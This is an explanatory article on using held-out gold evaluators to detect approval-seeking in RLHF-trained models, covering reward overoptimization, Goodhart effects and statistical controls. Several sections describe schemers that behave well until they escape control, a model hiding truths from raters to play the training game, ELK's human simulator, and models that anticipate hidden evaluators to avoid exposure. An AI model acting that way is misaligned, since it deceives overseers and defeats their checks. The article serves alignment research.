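# Held-out gold evaluators as a test for approval-seeking in trained models

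## Training a model against one evaluator and scoring it with another

A held-out gold evaluator is a human or automated reviewer whose scores researchers record while training an AI model but never use to train it. The training uses scores from another evaluator, which is usually cheaper and less reliable. If the training evaluator's score keeps rising while the held-out score stalls or falls, the model has learned to produce something that only the training evaluator rewards. AI safety researchers use this comparison to look for approval-seeking, in which a model forms a representation of its evaluator and chooses responses based on what it believes that evaluator rewards. However, the two scores can diverge for several reasons, and only some of them involve approval-seeking.

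### How preference training works

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use for goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as giving a helpful answer. It is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text from the web. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, which starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Researchers call this model the policy because they treat it as a rule for producing responses to prompts.

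Developers first collect comparisons. A person, or sometimes another AI model, looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model to these choices. This is usually a copy of the language model, altered so that it returns a single number for each response. For a chosen response *a* and a rejected response *b*, fitting minimizes the quantity

−log σ(r(*a*) − r(*b*)),

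where r is the reward model's score and σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead. Only differences enter the formula, so adding five points to every score changes nothing, and a reward model's numbers have no natural zero.

Finally, the developers optimize the policy against the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Most developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy:

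training reward = r − β × KL(optimized policy ‖ starting policy).

KL divergence measures that drift. To compute it, one takes responses written by the optimized policy, divides the probability that the optimized policy gives each response by the probability that the starting policy gave it, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy has moved one nat when its responses are, on geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable as they were under the starting policy. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes the drift.

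Lambert derives the policy that does best under this penalized reward. This policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The formula treats points that a response earns by being right the same as points it earns by making a good impression.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimize. The developer samples n responses to a prompt from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses both methods and gives the drift for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 nats for four samples and 5.9 nats for a thousand.

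Both methods optimize for whatever the evaluator rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that RLHF can amplify labelers' biases, reward model errors, wordiness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### How the two scores come apart

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions about stories of several thousand words. A hurried reader has three minutes for each question and accepts or rejects the answer, and the developer uses those verdicts to train the model. A careful reader who has read the whole story judges the same answers, but the developer stores these judgments without using them. The numbers below are invented.

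| Stage of training | Hurried reader accepts | Careful reader accepts | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| Midway | 65% | 52% | 3 |
| End | 80% | 45% | 25 |

During the first half of training, the model learns to address the question and find the relevant passage, and both readers accept more of its answers. During the second half, it increasingly gives long, confident answers, each with a quotation from the story. The hurried reader has no time to check whether the quotation supports the answer, but the careful reader checks and rejects more of these answers.

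The hurried reader is the trained-on evaluator, also known as the proxy. The careful reader is a held-out evaluator, and becomes a gold evaluator once the experimenters treat these judgments as the truth, whether or not they deserve it. The gap is the trained-on score minus the held-out score, after researchers have put both on one scale and set both to zero at the start of training:

gap = (trained-on score now − at start) − (held-out score now − at start).

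The initial ten-point gap between the evaluators therefore does not count, since one may be stricter than the other. The second half of this training run is a case of overoptimization, in which further gains on the trained-on score stop raising the gold score or start lowering it.

Scores are easy to compare when both evaluators report percentages. Reward model scores have no fixed zero, so they need to be adjusted first. Gao and colleagues shift each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero, standardize the spread of the gold scores, and recalibrate the proxies. They interpret the remaining gap between proxy and gold scores as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward. Some shortfall is expected even when an evaluator's errors are purely random, because selecting for high scores also selects for scores that are high by chance.

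Researchers use three kinds of held-out evaluator. A larger reward model or AI judge is cheap enough to run on many responses, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the evaluator used in training. An answer key shows whether a response is correct when the question has a known answer. Experts, or anyone with enough time and the right documents, can assess work that no answer key covers, but their labor is expensive, so they can assess only a small amount.

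None of these evaluators is a ground truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out mismatches between the gold labels and what people actually want. Labelers sometimes choose an option that only appears to match their intent. The paper gives the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. If the careful and hurried readers in the story example share a misreading, the model can learn it, and both scores will rise while the gap between them stays near zero. A large gap is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a small gap is of good behavior.

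### Held-out prompts and held-out evaluators

Holding out an evaluator is easily confused with holding out data, which machine-learning researchers do routinely. In the story example, the developer could give the trained model twenty unseen stories and ask the hurried reader to judge the answers. If acceptance stays near 80%, whatever the model learned carries over to new stories, but it may still have learned to attach impressive quotations to wrong answers.

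Lambert distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization. A model that overfits has memorized its training examples, so it does worse on new ones by the same measure. A model that overoptimizes improves by that measure even on new examples, but the measure itself is imperfect. Held-out prompts can expose memorization, but exposing a faulty measure requires a different evaluator. An experimenter can test for both at once by having a different evaluator judge answers to held-out prompts.

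Gao and colleagues use a gold reward model for two kinds of check in one experiment. It labels 100,000 comparisons, and they reserve 10% to test how well each proxy predicts labels outside its training data. The gold model also scores the optimized policy's responses. A proxy can predict the reserved labels well and still be a poor guide once optimization has pushed the policy toward responses unlike those in the comparisons.

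Bai and colleagues (2022), in an experiment that Lambert reproduces, split one set of human preferences in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained the policy against one and scored it with the other. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the test reward model. This design can catch quirks of a single fitted reward model, such as a high score for repeating some rare word. It is much less suited to catching the labelers' own errors, which are likely to appear in both halves. This is a serious limitation when testing for approval-seeking, because a model that had learned to impress the labelers would score well on both reward models. Such a test therefore needs a held-out evaluator that is better than the training evaluator as well as separate from it.

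### Four explanations for a gap

At the end of the story example, the hurried reader is at 80% and the careful reader is at 45%. At least four different models could produce those figures.

One explanation is that the model pursues the intended goal but lacks the ability to reach it. It may try to answer accurately but lose track of a long plot. Training can make its answers clearer and better organized, which the hurried reader rewards, without making more of them correct. This explanation fits a stalled held-out score better than a falling one. If it is right, accuracy should recover on shorter stories.

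Another is a model with reviewer-pleasing habits, meaning learned patterns, such as length or a confident tone, that raise its scores without the model representing any reviewer. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, which does not require a concept of a labeler. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, discuss an agent trained on a boat-racing game that circled endlessly and crashed into targets for points instead of finishing the race. They do not count this as reward-seeking, their term for approval-seeking, because the agent had no awareness of its situation. They concede that the boundary is blurry, since such awareness comes in degrees.

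A model might also seek approval for its own sake. In the story example, it would predict what a reader with three minutes to spare is likely to accept, and write that. Cotra calls such models "Sycophants" in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. Her analogy is an eight-year-old heir who must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company and can judge the candidates only by interviews and work trials. The candidates who can pass include "Saints", who want to help, Sycophants, who want only to keep the child happy in the short term, and others who have their own plans for the money.

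Cotra's "Schemers", the candidates with plans of their own, correspond to a model that seeks approval as a means to something else. She imagines a model trained to design drugs that ends up motivated to understand physics. Once it realizes that its trainers would remove this motivation, it acts exactly as they wish until they can no longer control it. Højmark and colleagues make the same distinction between "terminal" and "instrumental" reward-seekers, but their definition of reward-seeking covers both, because both kinds act on their beliefs about what earns reward while oversight is present.

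In April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, a user told it that they felt they were both "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied with admiration. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce this kind of reply if it puts too much weight on being supportive relative to being accurate. We can't tell from the transcript alone whether the model had a habit of agreeing or was tracking what reviewers like, because either could have produced the same reply.

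Training does not reliably separate these models either. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that reinforcement learning strengthens the internal patterns that led to the rewarded behavior. It equally strengthens patterns that lead to the same behavior, whatever goals they serve. A flawed reward can even put the intended motivation at a disadvantage. If some of the tests for a coding task are wrong, a model that writes only correct code will score below one that also satisfies the faulty tests.

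Researchers disagree about whether training favors habits or approval-seeking. Mallen and Shlegeris give an argument for each side. A model with a separate habit for every situation does badly in new situations, where training will strengthen any general tendency to work out what scores well. But developers may use only a handful of reward functions, and then one narrow motivation for each could earn nearly the full reward. Cotra reports a similar split. Optimists expect advanced models to act largely out of habit or on goals of limited scope, and find her analogy too anthropomorphic, while pessimists think long-term goals are a simple and natural route to good performance on complex tasks. Neither argument is strong evidence about any particular model, so Højmark and colleagues alter what a model believes about its grader to see whether its behavior changes.

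### When the reviewer is absent or easily fooled

The four models have different consequences once the developer releases them to people who have not read the story and will not check the answers. The model that lacks ability will keep making the mistakes it made in training, though a more capable successor should make fewer. The model with reviewer-pleasing habits will probably write the same long, confident answers whether or not anyone is grading them. Those answers can do harm, but the developer can find the pattern by sampling ordinary use and can change the reward that produced it.

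How an approval-seeking model will act is harder to predict from its behavior under review, because that behavior depends on what the model believes about the reviewer. Højmark and colleagues argue that approval-seeking fails where alignment is most needed. If the grader is flawed, the model pursues what looks correct over what is correct, and if there is no grader, the approval it was tracking is undefined. Cotra gives the example of a financial adviser model that earns approval by making its customers money. It might put them into Ponzi schemes, whose returns look excellent until the schemes collapse.

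Correcting the model also becomes less reliable. Developers who discover the bad advice can penalize it, but the model may respond by concealing the behavior better. Cotra doubts that developers could distinguish this from real improvement if the model were skilled enough. Højmark and colleagues also worry that such training may change only what the model believes graders reward in that setting, not its underlying preferences.

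A schemer, a model that seeks approval only as a means to another goal, has no reason to keep earning it once reviewers can no longer affect that goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes models that seek to do well in training and evaluation for its own sake as in many ways notably safer than schemers, though still a cause for substantial concern. One reason they are safer is that they may be easier to expose. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks reward for its own sake should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that seeks lasting influence should decline to avoid being exposed, and a model that simply does what its developers intend should also decline.

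## What a widening gap implies in principle

Over the invented training run, the hurried reader's acceptance rate rises by 30 points and the careful reader's by 5. We can't conclude from these two scores even that the answers improved a little and the hurried reader overrated the improvement, though that is a natural interpretation.

### Quality and error in the two scores

Each score is the sum of true quality and the evaluator's error. Both evaluators make some of the same errors, and each makes some of its own:

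trained-on score = Q + S + T

held-out score = Q + S + H.

Q is true quality, which in the story example is the share of answers that are correct. S is the error that the evaluators share, T is the training evaluator's own error and H is the held-out evaluator's own error. An error is positive if the evaluator accepts more answers than it should and negative if it accepts fewer. When we subtract one score from the other and measure the change since the start of training, Q and S both cancel:

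gap = change in T − change in H.

The gap therefore tracks only errors the two evaluators do not share. Three very different training runs could produce the scores in the story example. The figures below are changes in percentage points.

| What happened | True quality | Shared error | Hurried reader's own error | Careful reader's own error | Hurried score | Careful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
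| The hurried reader was fooled | +5 | 0 | +25 | 0 | +30 | +5 |
| The careful reader was wrong | +30 | 0 | 0 | −25 | +30 | +5 |
| Both readers were fooled | −15 | +20 | +25 | 0 | +30 | +5 |

The gap can widen because the gold evaluator is wrong, even when the model has learned exactly what the developer wanted. This happens when an answer key lists only one wording and the model learns to give correct answers in other words. It also happens when a held-out judge cannot follow a sound argument that the model has learned to make.

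When both readers are fooled, both scores rise even though the answers get worse. The gap is still 25 points, because it measures only the deception that the careful reader caught.

### A gap from selection alone

A gap can appear even if the model never changes. Gao and colleagues consider a simple case in which the proxy score equals the gold score plus random noise. Gao and colleagues call the gold score X and the noise Z, and assume that the two are independent and that X follows a normal distribution. If Z is also normal and both average zero, a response with proxy score *p* has an expected gold score of

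*p* × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Var is variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the covariance of the two scores, Var(X), divided by the variance of the proxy, Var(X) + Var(Z). A high proxy score reflects both quality and luck, and the formula splits the score between them in proportion to their variances. It also holds approximately for non-normal noise that stays within a narrow range.

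Suppose both variances are 1. The fraction is then one half, and the proxy has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-100 sampling therefore gives a proxy score of about 3.5 and a gold score of about 1.8. The other rows of this table are calculated the same way.

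| Responses sampled | Drift from the starting policy, in nats | Expected proxy score | Expected gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The gap widens steadily from zero to 2.3. But best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The same unchanged model wrote all 1,000 responses, so it cannot have learned to seek approval during the experiment. Earlier training might already have made it seek approval, but that would affect a single sampled response just as much and would not explain why the gap grows with the number of samples.

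A held-out evaluator that shares some of the proxy's errors makes this gap look smaller. Suppose that half of the proxy's noise variance comes from shared errors. Best-of-100 sampling still gives a proxy score of 3.5 and a true quality of 1.8, but the held-out score is now about 2.7. The measured gap is therefore 0.9 instead of 1.8, even though the responses are no better.

In this simple case, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues, however, saw gold scores fall under heavy optimization. They conclude that either the noise in their experiments violated the assumptions or something other than noise contributed to the fall.

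Extreme errors in the measure can make the gold score fall, so a falling score is no better proof of a learned goal than a stalled one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of goal and error with other kinds of noise. If the errors are normally distributed, optimizing the measure does little harm. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. For example, a reward model might misjudge most responses only slightly but give an enormous score to the one in ten thousand that is nonsense. A developer who samples ten responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will probably get a good response, but one who samples a hundred thousand will almost certainly get the nonsense.

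### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect in the best-of-100 example, where selecting for a high score also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. A developer can at least predict it by using the formula above to discount high scores.

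*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. The measure may be a simplification that was accurate enough for ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change past some point. For example, an instrument may read too low when the wind is stronger than it was built to withstand. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model fitted to comparisons in which the longer answer was always better. The model keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They expect this effect to account for most of the decline in their gold scores.

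*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy may then add words without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may both rise, but each score now predicts the other less well.

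*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. In the standard example, a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it.

Only adversarial Goodhart involves a model that acts on its evaluator. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see it because they thought their GPT-3-series models were not powerful enough, and they warn that their results may not extrapolate to models that are powerful enough. Developers in 2026 train much more capable models, so they can't assume their models are too weak for it.

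Adversarial Goodhart is difficult to recognize from the scores because, as Manheim and Garrabrant explain, the agent works through the other three effects. It can favor responses that the evaluator happens to misjudge, produce kinds of responses the evaluator has never seen, or manipulate a feature the evaluator relies on. A model that writes longer responses because it believes the rater likes length will produce the same pair of curves as a model that does so out of habit. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy defines some effects by their statistics and the adversarial one by the presence of an agent, though its author has largely come to accept this. The mismatch matters to anyone who has only the scores, since statistics cannot show whether an agent was present.

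### Approval-seeking without a gap

The reverse error is also possible. A model can seek approval and show no gap at all.

An approval-seeking model will show no widening gap if the training evaluator is accurate. Suppose the developer replaces the hurried reader with someone who knows the story well and checks every quotation. A model that seeks only this reader's approval has to answer correctly to get it, so its training and gold scores rise together. The motive would matter only later, when the model answers a user who does not check.

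A gap will also fail to open if the training evaluator and the gold evaluator have the same blind spots. The model could understand in detail how both misread answers and exploit that misreading every time, and their scores would still agree.

Finally, the model may anticipate the hidden evaluator. Developers publish their methods, and a model that has read about them could guess that someone better informed than the training evaluator will look at its answers. It could then write for the strictest reader it thinks likely. This lowers its reward wherever the two evaluators disagree, so a model that cares only about its current training score has a reason not to do it. But an "influence-seeker", as described in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, wants to remain the model that developers deploy, and it gives up reward whenever doing so improves its chances.

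Developers can produce this outcome without intending to. If a company trains ten models and releases the one with the smallest gap, it has used the held-out evaluator to select a model, even though the evaluator's scores never entered training. Redwood Research warns that this kind of selection can remove the visible reward-seekers and leave ones that are harder to detect. It adds that keeping evaluations out of the training loop is not enough, because other changes to training might also make a model more inclined to avoid notice.

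### How much a gap should change a belief

Approval-seeking doesn't always produce a widening gap, and a gap can also have other causes. Its value as evidence therefore depends on how much more often it occurs in models that seek approval than in models that don't. An example with invented numbers shows how weak this evidence can be.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that training has produced an approval-seeking model and an 80% chance that it has produced one with reviewer-pleasing habits. Suppose also that 90% of approval-seeking models would show a gap, as would 80% of models with reviewer-pleasing habits. Out of 1,000 models, 200 would seek approval, and 180 of those would show a gap. The other 800 would have the habits, and 640 of those would show a gap. Of the 820 models with a gap, 180 would seek approval, so seeing a gap raises the researcher's estimate from 20%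 to about 22%.

The gap has raised the researcher's estimate by two percentage points. Repeating the experiment helps little, because it would take twelve independent gaps of this kind to push the estimate past 50%, and repeated gaps are rarely independent. For example, a model that habitually writes long answers will do so for every set of prompts.

Under these assumptions, a researcher learns somewhat more from the absence of a gap. Of the 180 models without one, 20 seek approval, so the estimate falls to 11%. But this assumes that approval-seeking models rarely avoid a gap. If they avoid one 30% of the time, because some of them anticipate the hidden evaluator, then 60 of the 220 models without a gap seek approval, and finding no gap would raise the estimate to 27%.

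A better test would use a result that habits seldom produce. If 90% of approval-seeking models and only 10% of models with habits gave that result, observing it once would raise the estimated probability that a model is approval-seeking from 20% to 69%.

### Why training might reward playing to the evaluator

The 20% prior was arbitrary. Alignment researchers have tried to work out from theory how likely training is to produce a model that represents its evaluator. Much of that work starts from the fact that training labels record what people believe.

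*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences produce good footage by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. The AI's predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict what the camera will show.

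The owners want this information, so they add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. They train the reporter on easy scenarios in which people can be confident of the right answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones.

At least two reporters would do well in this training. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's account of what is happening in the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. In easy scenarios the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same scores. In a hard scenario, where a thief has left a convincing fake, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

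Labeling mistakes break the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator. Suppose people answer 990 of 1,000 training questions correctly. The direct translator will match 990 labels, and the human simulator will match all 1,000, including the ten mistakes. Training that rewards agreement with the labels will then favor the simulator.

The human simulator is close to an approval-seeking model, since it represents the evaluator and its answers depend on that representation. However, it does not need to want anything and could be just a procedure for producing answers. A held-out evaluator would find no gap between the two reporters in the easy scenarios. In the hard ones, it could tell them apart only if it had information the labelers lacked, for example because the experimenters had planted the fake diamond themselves.

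Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even when nobody has such knowledge. They considered adding more cameras and more attentive reviewers, but think that sophisticated enough plans could defeat both. They have no argument to rule out training finding the simulator, though they do not claim that it will. Later proposals have also met counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator ignores most of that state. But a simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video.

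Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, applies similar reasoning to a model with goals and plans. She imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a very capable model on many kinds of task. The model knows that it is in training and understands its raters about as well as a college student understands a professor whose politics affect the grades. Where the raters are wrong and the model knows better, an honest answer scores lower than the answer the raters believe. In Cotra's example, the Catholic Church trains such a model in the 1400s, and if the model discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would score higher by hiding the discovery.

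A model that learns where its raters make mistakes can get more reward than an honest one by telling the truth where the raters recognize it and flattering them where they don't. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". She says that simple remedies, including more thoughtful and better-informed raters, would not remove the incentive. Better raters would make fewer mistakes, but the model would still be rewarded for exploiting the remaining ones.

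The argument assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that human feedback is enough to produce models that can do advanced science, and that developers take only basic precautions. Cotra states these assumptions openly and does not fully endorse them. Even if they hold, the argument establishes only which behavior would earn the most reward. It leaves open whether training will produce that behavior and, if it does, what motive will lie behind it.

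### Motives that produce the same responses

If two models write the same responses to a set of prompts, every evaluator will give those responses the same scores. A better held-out evaluator can reveal more about the responses, but it cannot distinguish between two motives that lead to identical ones.

Mallen and Shlegeris's selection argument suggests that this situation may be common. *Fitness-Seekers* names three kinds of model that would all earn nearly the maximum reward in training: fitness-seekers, which want reward or something closely tied to being selected; schemers; and "kludges", whose patchwork of narrower drives happens to produce high-scoring behavior. Which kind emerges therefore depends on properties other than reward, such as how simple each motivation is for the model to represent.

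Redwood Research gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer has to retain the reasoning that it should pursue reward only while this serves its long-term goal, and a fitness-seeker doesn't need that reasoning. The reasoning may gradually disappear if the model never needs it during training. Redwood Research still considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

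It draws a similarly limited conclusion about held-out evaluators. If developers keep some high-quality oversight out of training and the model does badly on it, they have evidence that the model exploits its reward and is misaligned, but not that it seeks reward in particular. A schemer might also exploit flaws in the reward so that training doesn't replace it with a model that exploits them.

Some researchers reject the inference that a model that earns high reward must want reward. If a model answered well because it searched the story for the relevant passage, reinforcement learning strengthens the searching. It strengthens a thought about the reader only if the model had that thought and it contributed to the answer. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for everything that reliably goes with reward, such as finding the right passage. Evolution selected humans for passing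 on their genes, yet most people care far more about food, friends and family than about how many copies of their genes exist. By the same reasoning, a model could earn a very high reward without making reward its aim.

This objection is most convincing for a model that starts with no concept of a grader. A language model has already been trained on text about exams, reviewers and preference training before reinforcement learning begins, so it may be able to reason about what a rater would like from the first step. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen that reasoning. The objection still shows that training on approval does not automatically produce approval-seeking, so experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

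The selection argument also leaves out how a model's motivations might change as the model reflects on them, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges. So even a correct inference about the model's motive at the end of training might later stop being true.

### Controls that remove rival explanations

Researchers can rule out several explanations for a gap by adding comparisons to the experiment. Most of these comparisons test for lack of ability, selection effects or a faulty held-out evaluator. They are much less useful for distinguishing approval-seeking from habits, because the same training scores produce both.

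Researchers can check whether the model lacks the ability by asking it to do the task in a different way. In the story example, the developer could show the trained model one of its own answers and ask whether the quotation supports it. If the model correctly says no, it can recognize the problem, so inability is no longer a good explanation for the bad answer. A wrong reply is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to tell or may be giving the answer that a hurried reader would believe, as a human simulator would.

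As a further check, researchers can train a twin from a copy of the starting model, using the same prompts and number of steps but with the gold score as the reward. If the twin reaches a much higher gold score than the original, the model could learn the task and the choice of training evaluator made the difference. However, the gold evaluator is no longer held out for the twin, which may have learned to exploit its errors too, so researchers need another evaluator to compare the two models. If they have an answer key, they can train the twin on correctness instead.

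Best-of-n sampling shows how large a gap selection would produce without any learning. Researchers increase n until the winning responses from the starting model match the trained model's average proxy score, then compare gold scores. They should not match the two methods by KL divergence, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence for the same amount of optimization. If the gold scores agree, the gap is no evidence that the model learned anything beyond what selection would have picked out.

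If the gap is larger after reinforcement learning than after sampling, training reached responses that sampling did not, but these may still come from habit. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the two methods looked broadly similar when matched by proxy score, though reinforcement learning had the larger gap at first and later reached a higher peak gold score. The researchers considered these models too weak to manipulate the evaluator, so a larger gap early in training is not a sign of approval-seeking.

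The held-out evaluator also needs checking. A third reviewer, with more time or better information, can examine a random sample of the responses on which the held-out and training evaluators disagree. If this reviewer often agrees with the training evaluator, part of the gap comes from the held-out evaluator's mistakes. The reviewer should also examine some responses that both evaluators accepted, since shared errors will be among those.

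One more control applies to developers who use inoculation prompting, which instructs the model during training to exploit flaws in the reward. This is meant to make exploitation count as following instructions, so that the model does not learn to do it unasked. A gap on prompts that contain the instruction may show only that the model is obedient, so Redwood Research suggests testing the model on prompts without it. If the model still exploits the reward, obedience does not explain this, and the result is evidence of misalignment.

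## Synthetic experiments with a gold reward model

Before researchers used large reward models as gold evaluators, they used people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They fitted a reward model to people's choices between summaries, then optimized a series of policies against it, from lightly to very heavily. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries, but labelers liked them less under heavier optimization, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

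Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling to optimize ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward models. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, so this early peak cannot have come from a policy learning about its judge.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a second reward model in place of people for the split-data experiment described earlier. They ran the experiment at seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored every policy with test models of all seven sizes. The training and test scores eventually diverged in every case. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. Small policies trained against equally small reward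 models eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter test model.

The second reward model was independent of the first but not designed to be better, and Bai and colleagues warn that the two could fail in the same way. In one of their test cases, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a Google search, and the other is fluent but gives the wrong number of electors. Their reward models strongly favored the fluent answer, and a model fitted to the other half of the data might well favor it too.

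### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues wanted far more judgments than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model instead. It had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human preferences to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. The experiment had four steps.

1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs. It always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred.
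2. The researchers fitted proxy reward models to 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.
4. The gold model scored the resulting responses.

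The gold model is better than the proxy by design, because the proxy is a smaller model trained to copy it. The gold model also takes little compute to run, so the researchers could plot whole curves instead of a few points.

They plotted these curves against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Bai and colleagues had explained that for small changes to a policy, the reward grows in proportion to the change, while the KL divergence grows with its square. The reward should therefore rise linearly with *d*, and in their training runs it roughly did.

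Gao and colleagues found that two formulas described the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The starting policy scores zero. The constant α describes how fast the gold score would rise without overoptimization, and β describes how strongly further optimization lowers it. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different ones on their data, not by deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it still held when they checked it on samples of up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near the start of training, because its slope at *d* = 0 is infinite.

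### Where the gold score peaks

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at

*d* = α / 2β, with a gold score of α² / 4β.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log *d*, so the peak is at

*d* = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β*d*.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples per prompt. Drawing 60,000 samples instead raises the proxy score but lowers the gold score from 1.25 to 1.16.

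If α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at *d* = e², or about 7.4, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 55 nats. The table compares the two examples.

| | Half the peak distance | Peak | Twice the peak distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n: KL divergence, in nats | 1.6 | 6.3 | 25 |
| Best-of-n: gold score | 0.94 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning: KL divergence, in nats | 14 | 55 | 218 |
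| Reinforcement learning: gold score | 1.25 | 1.48 | 0.91 |

At twice the peak distance, the best-of-n formula gives zero and the reinforcement learning formula gives 61% of the peak, whatever the constants. In this example, nobody would see the zero in practice, because best-of-n needs about 200 billion samples to reach 25 nats. Reinforcement learning covers such distances easily because each step starts from the previous step's policy. Gao and colleagues found that its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

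### The same curve in other experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score with publicly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and their gold model had 7 billion. They also flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels at random, because human labelers disagree about that often, and the gold score still rose and then fell.

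The curve can also appear without a reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers train the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, making each chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarizers with DPO and two related methods and used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. As the summarizers moved away from the starting model, their win rate rose and then fell. Under weak KL penalties, most of them did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

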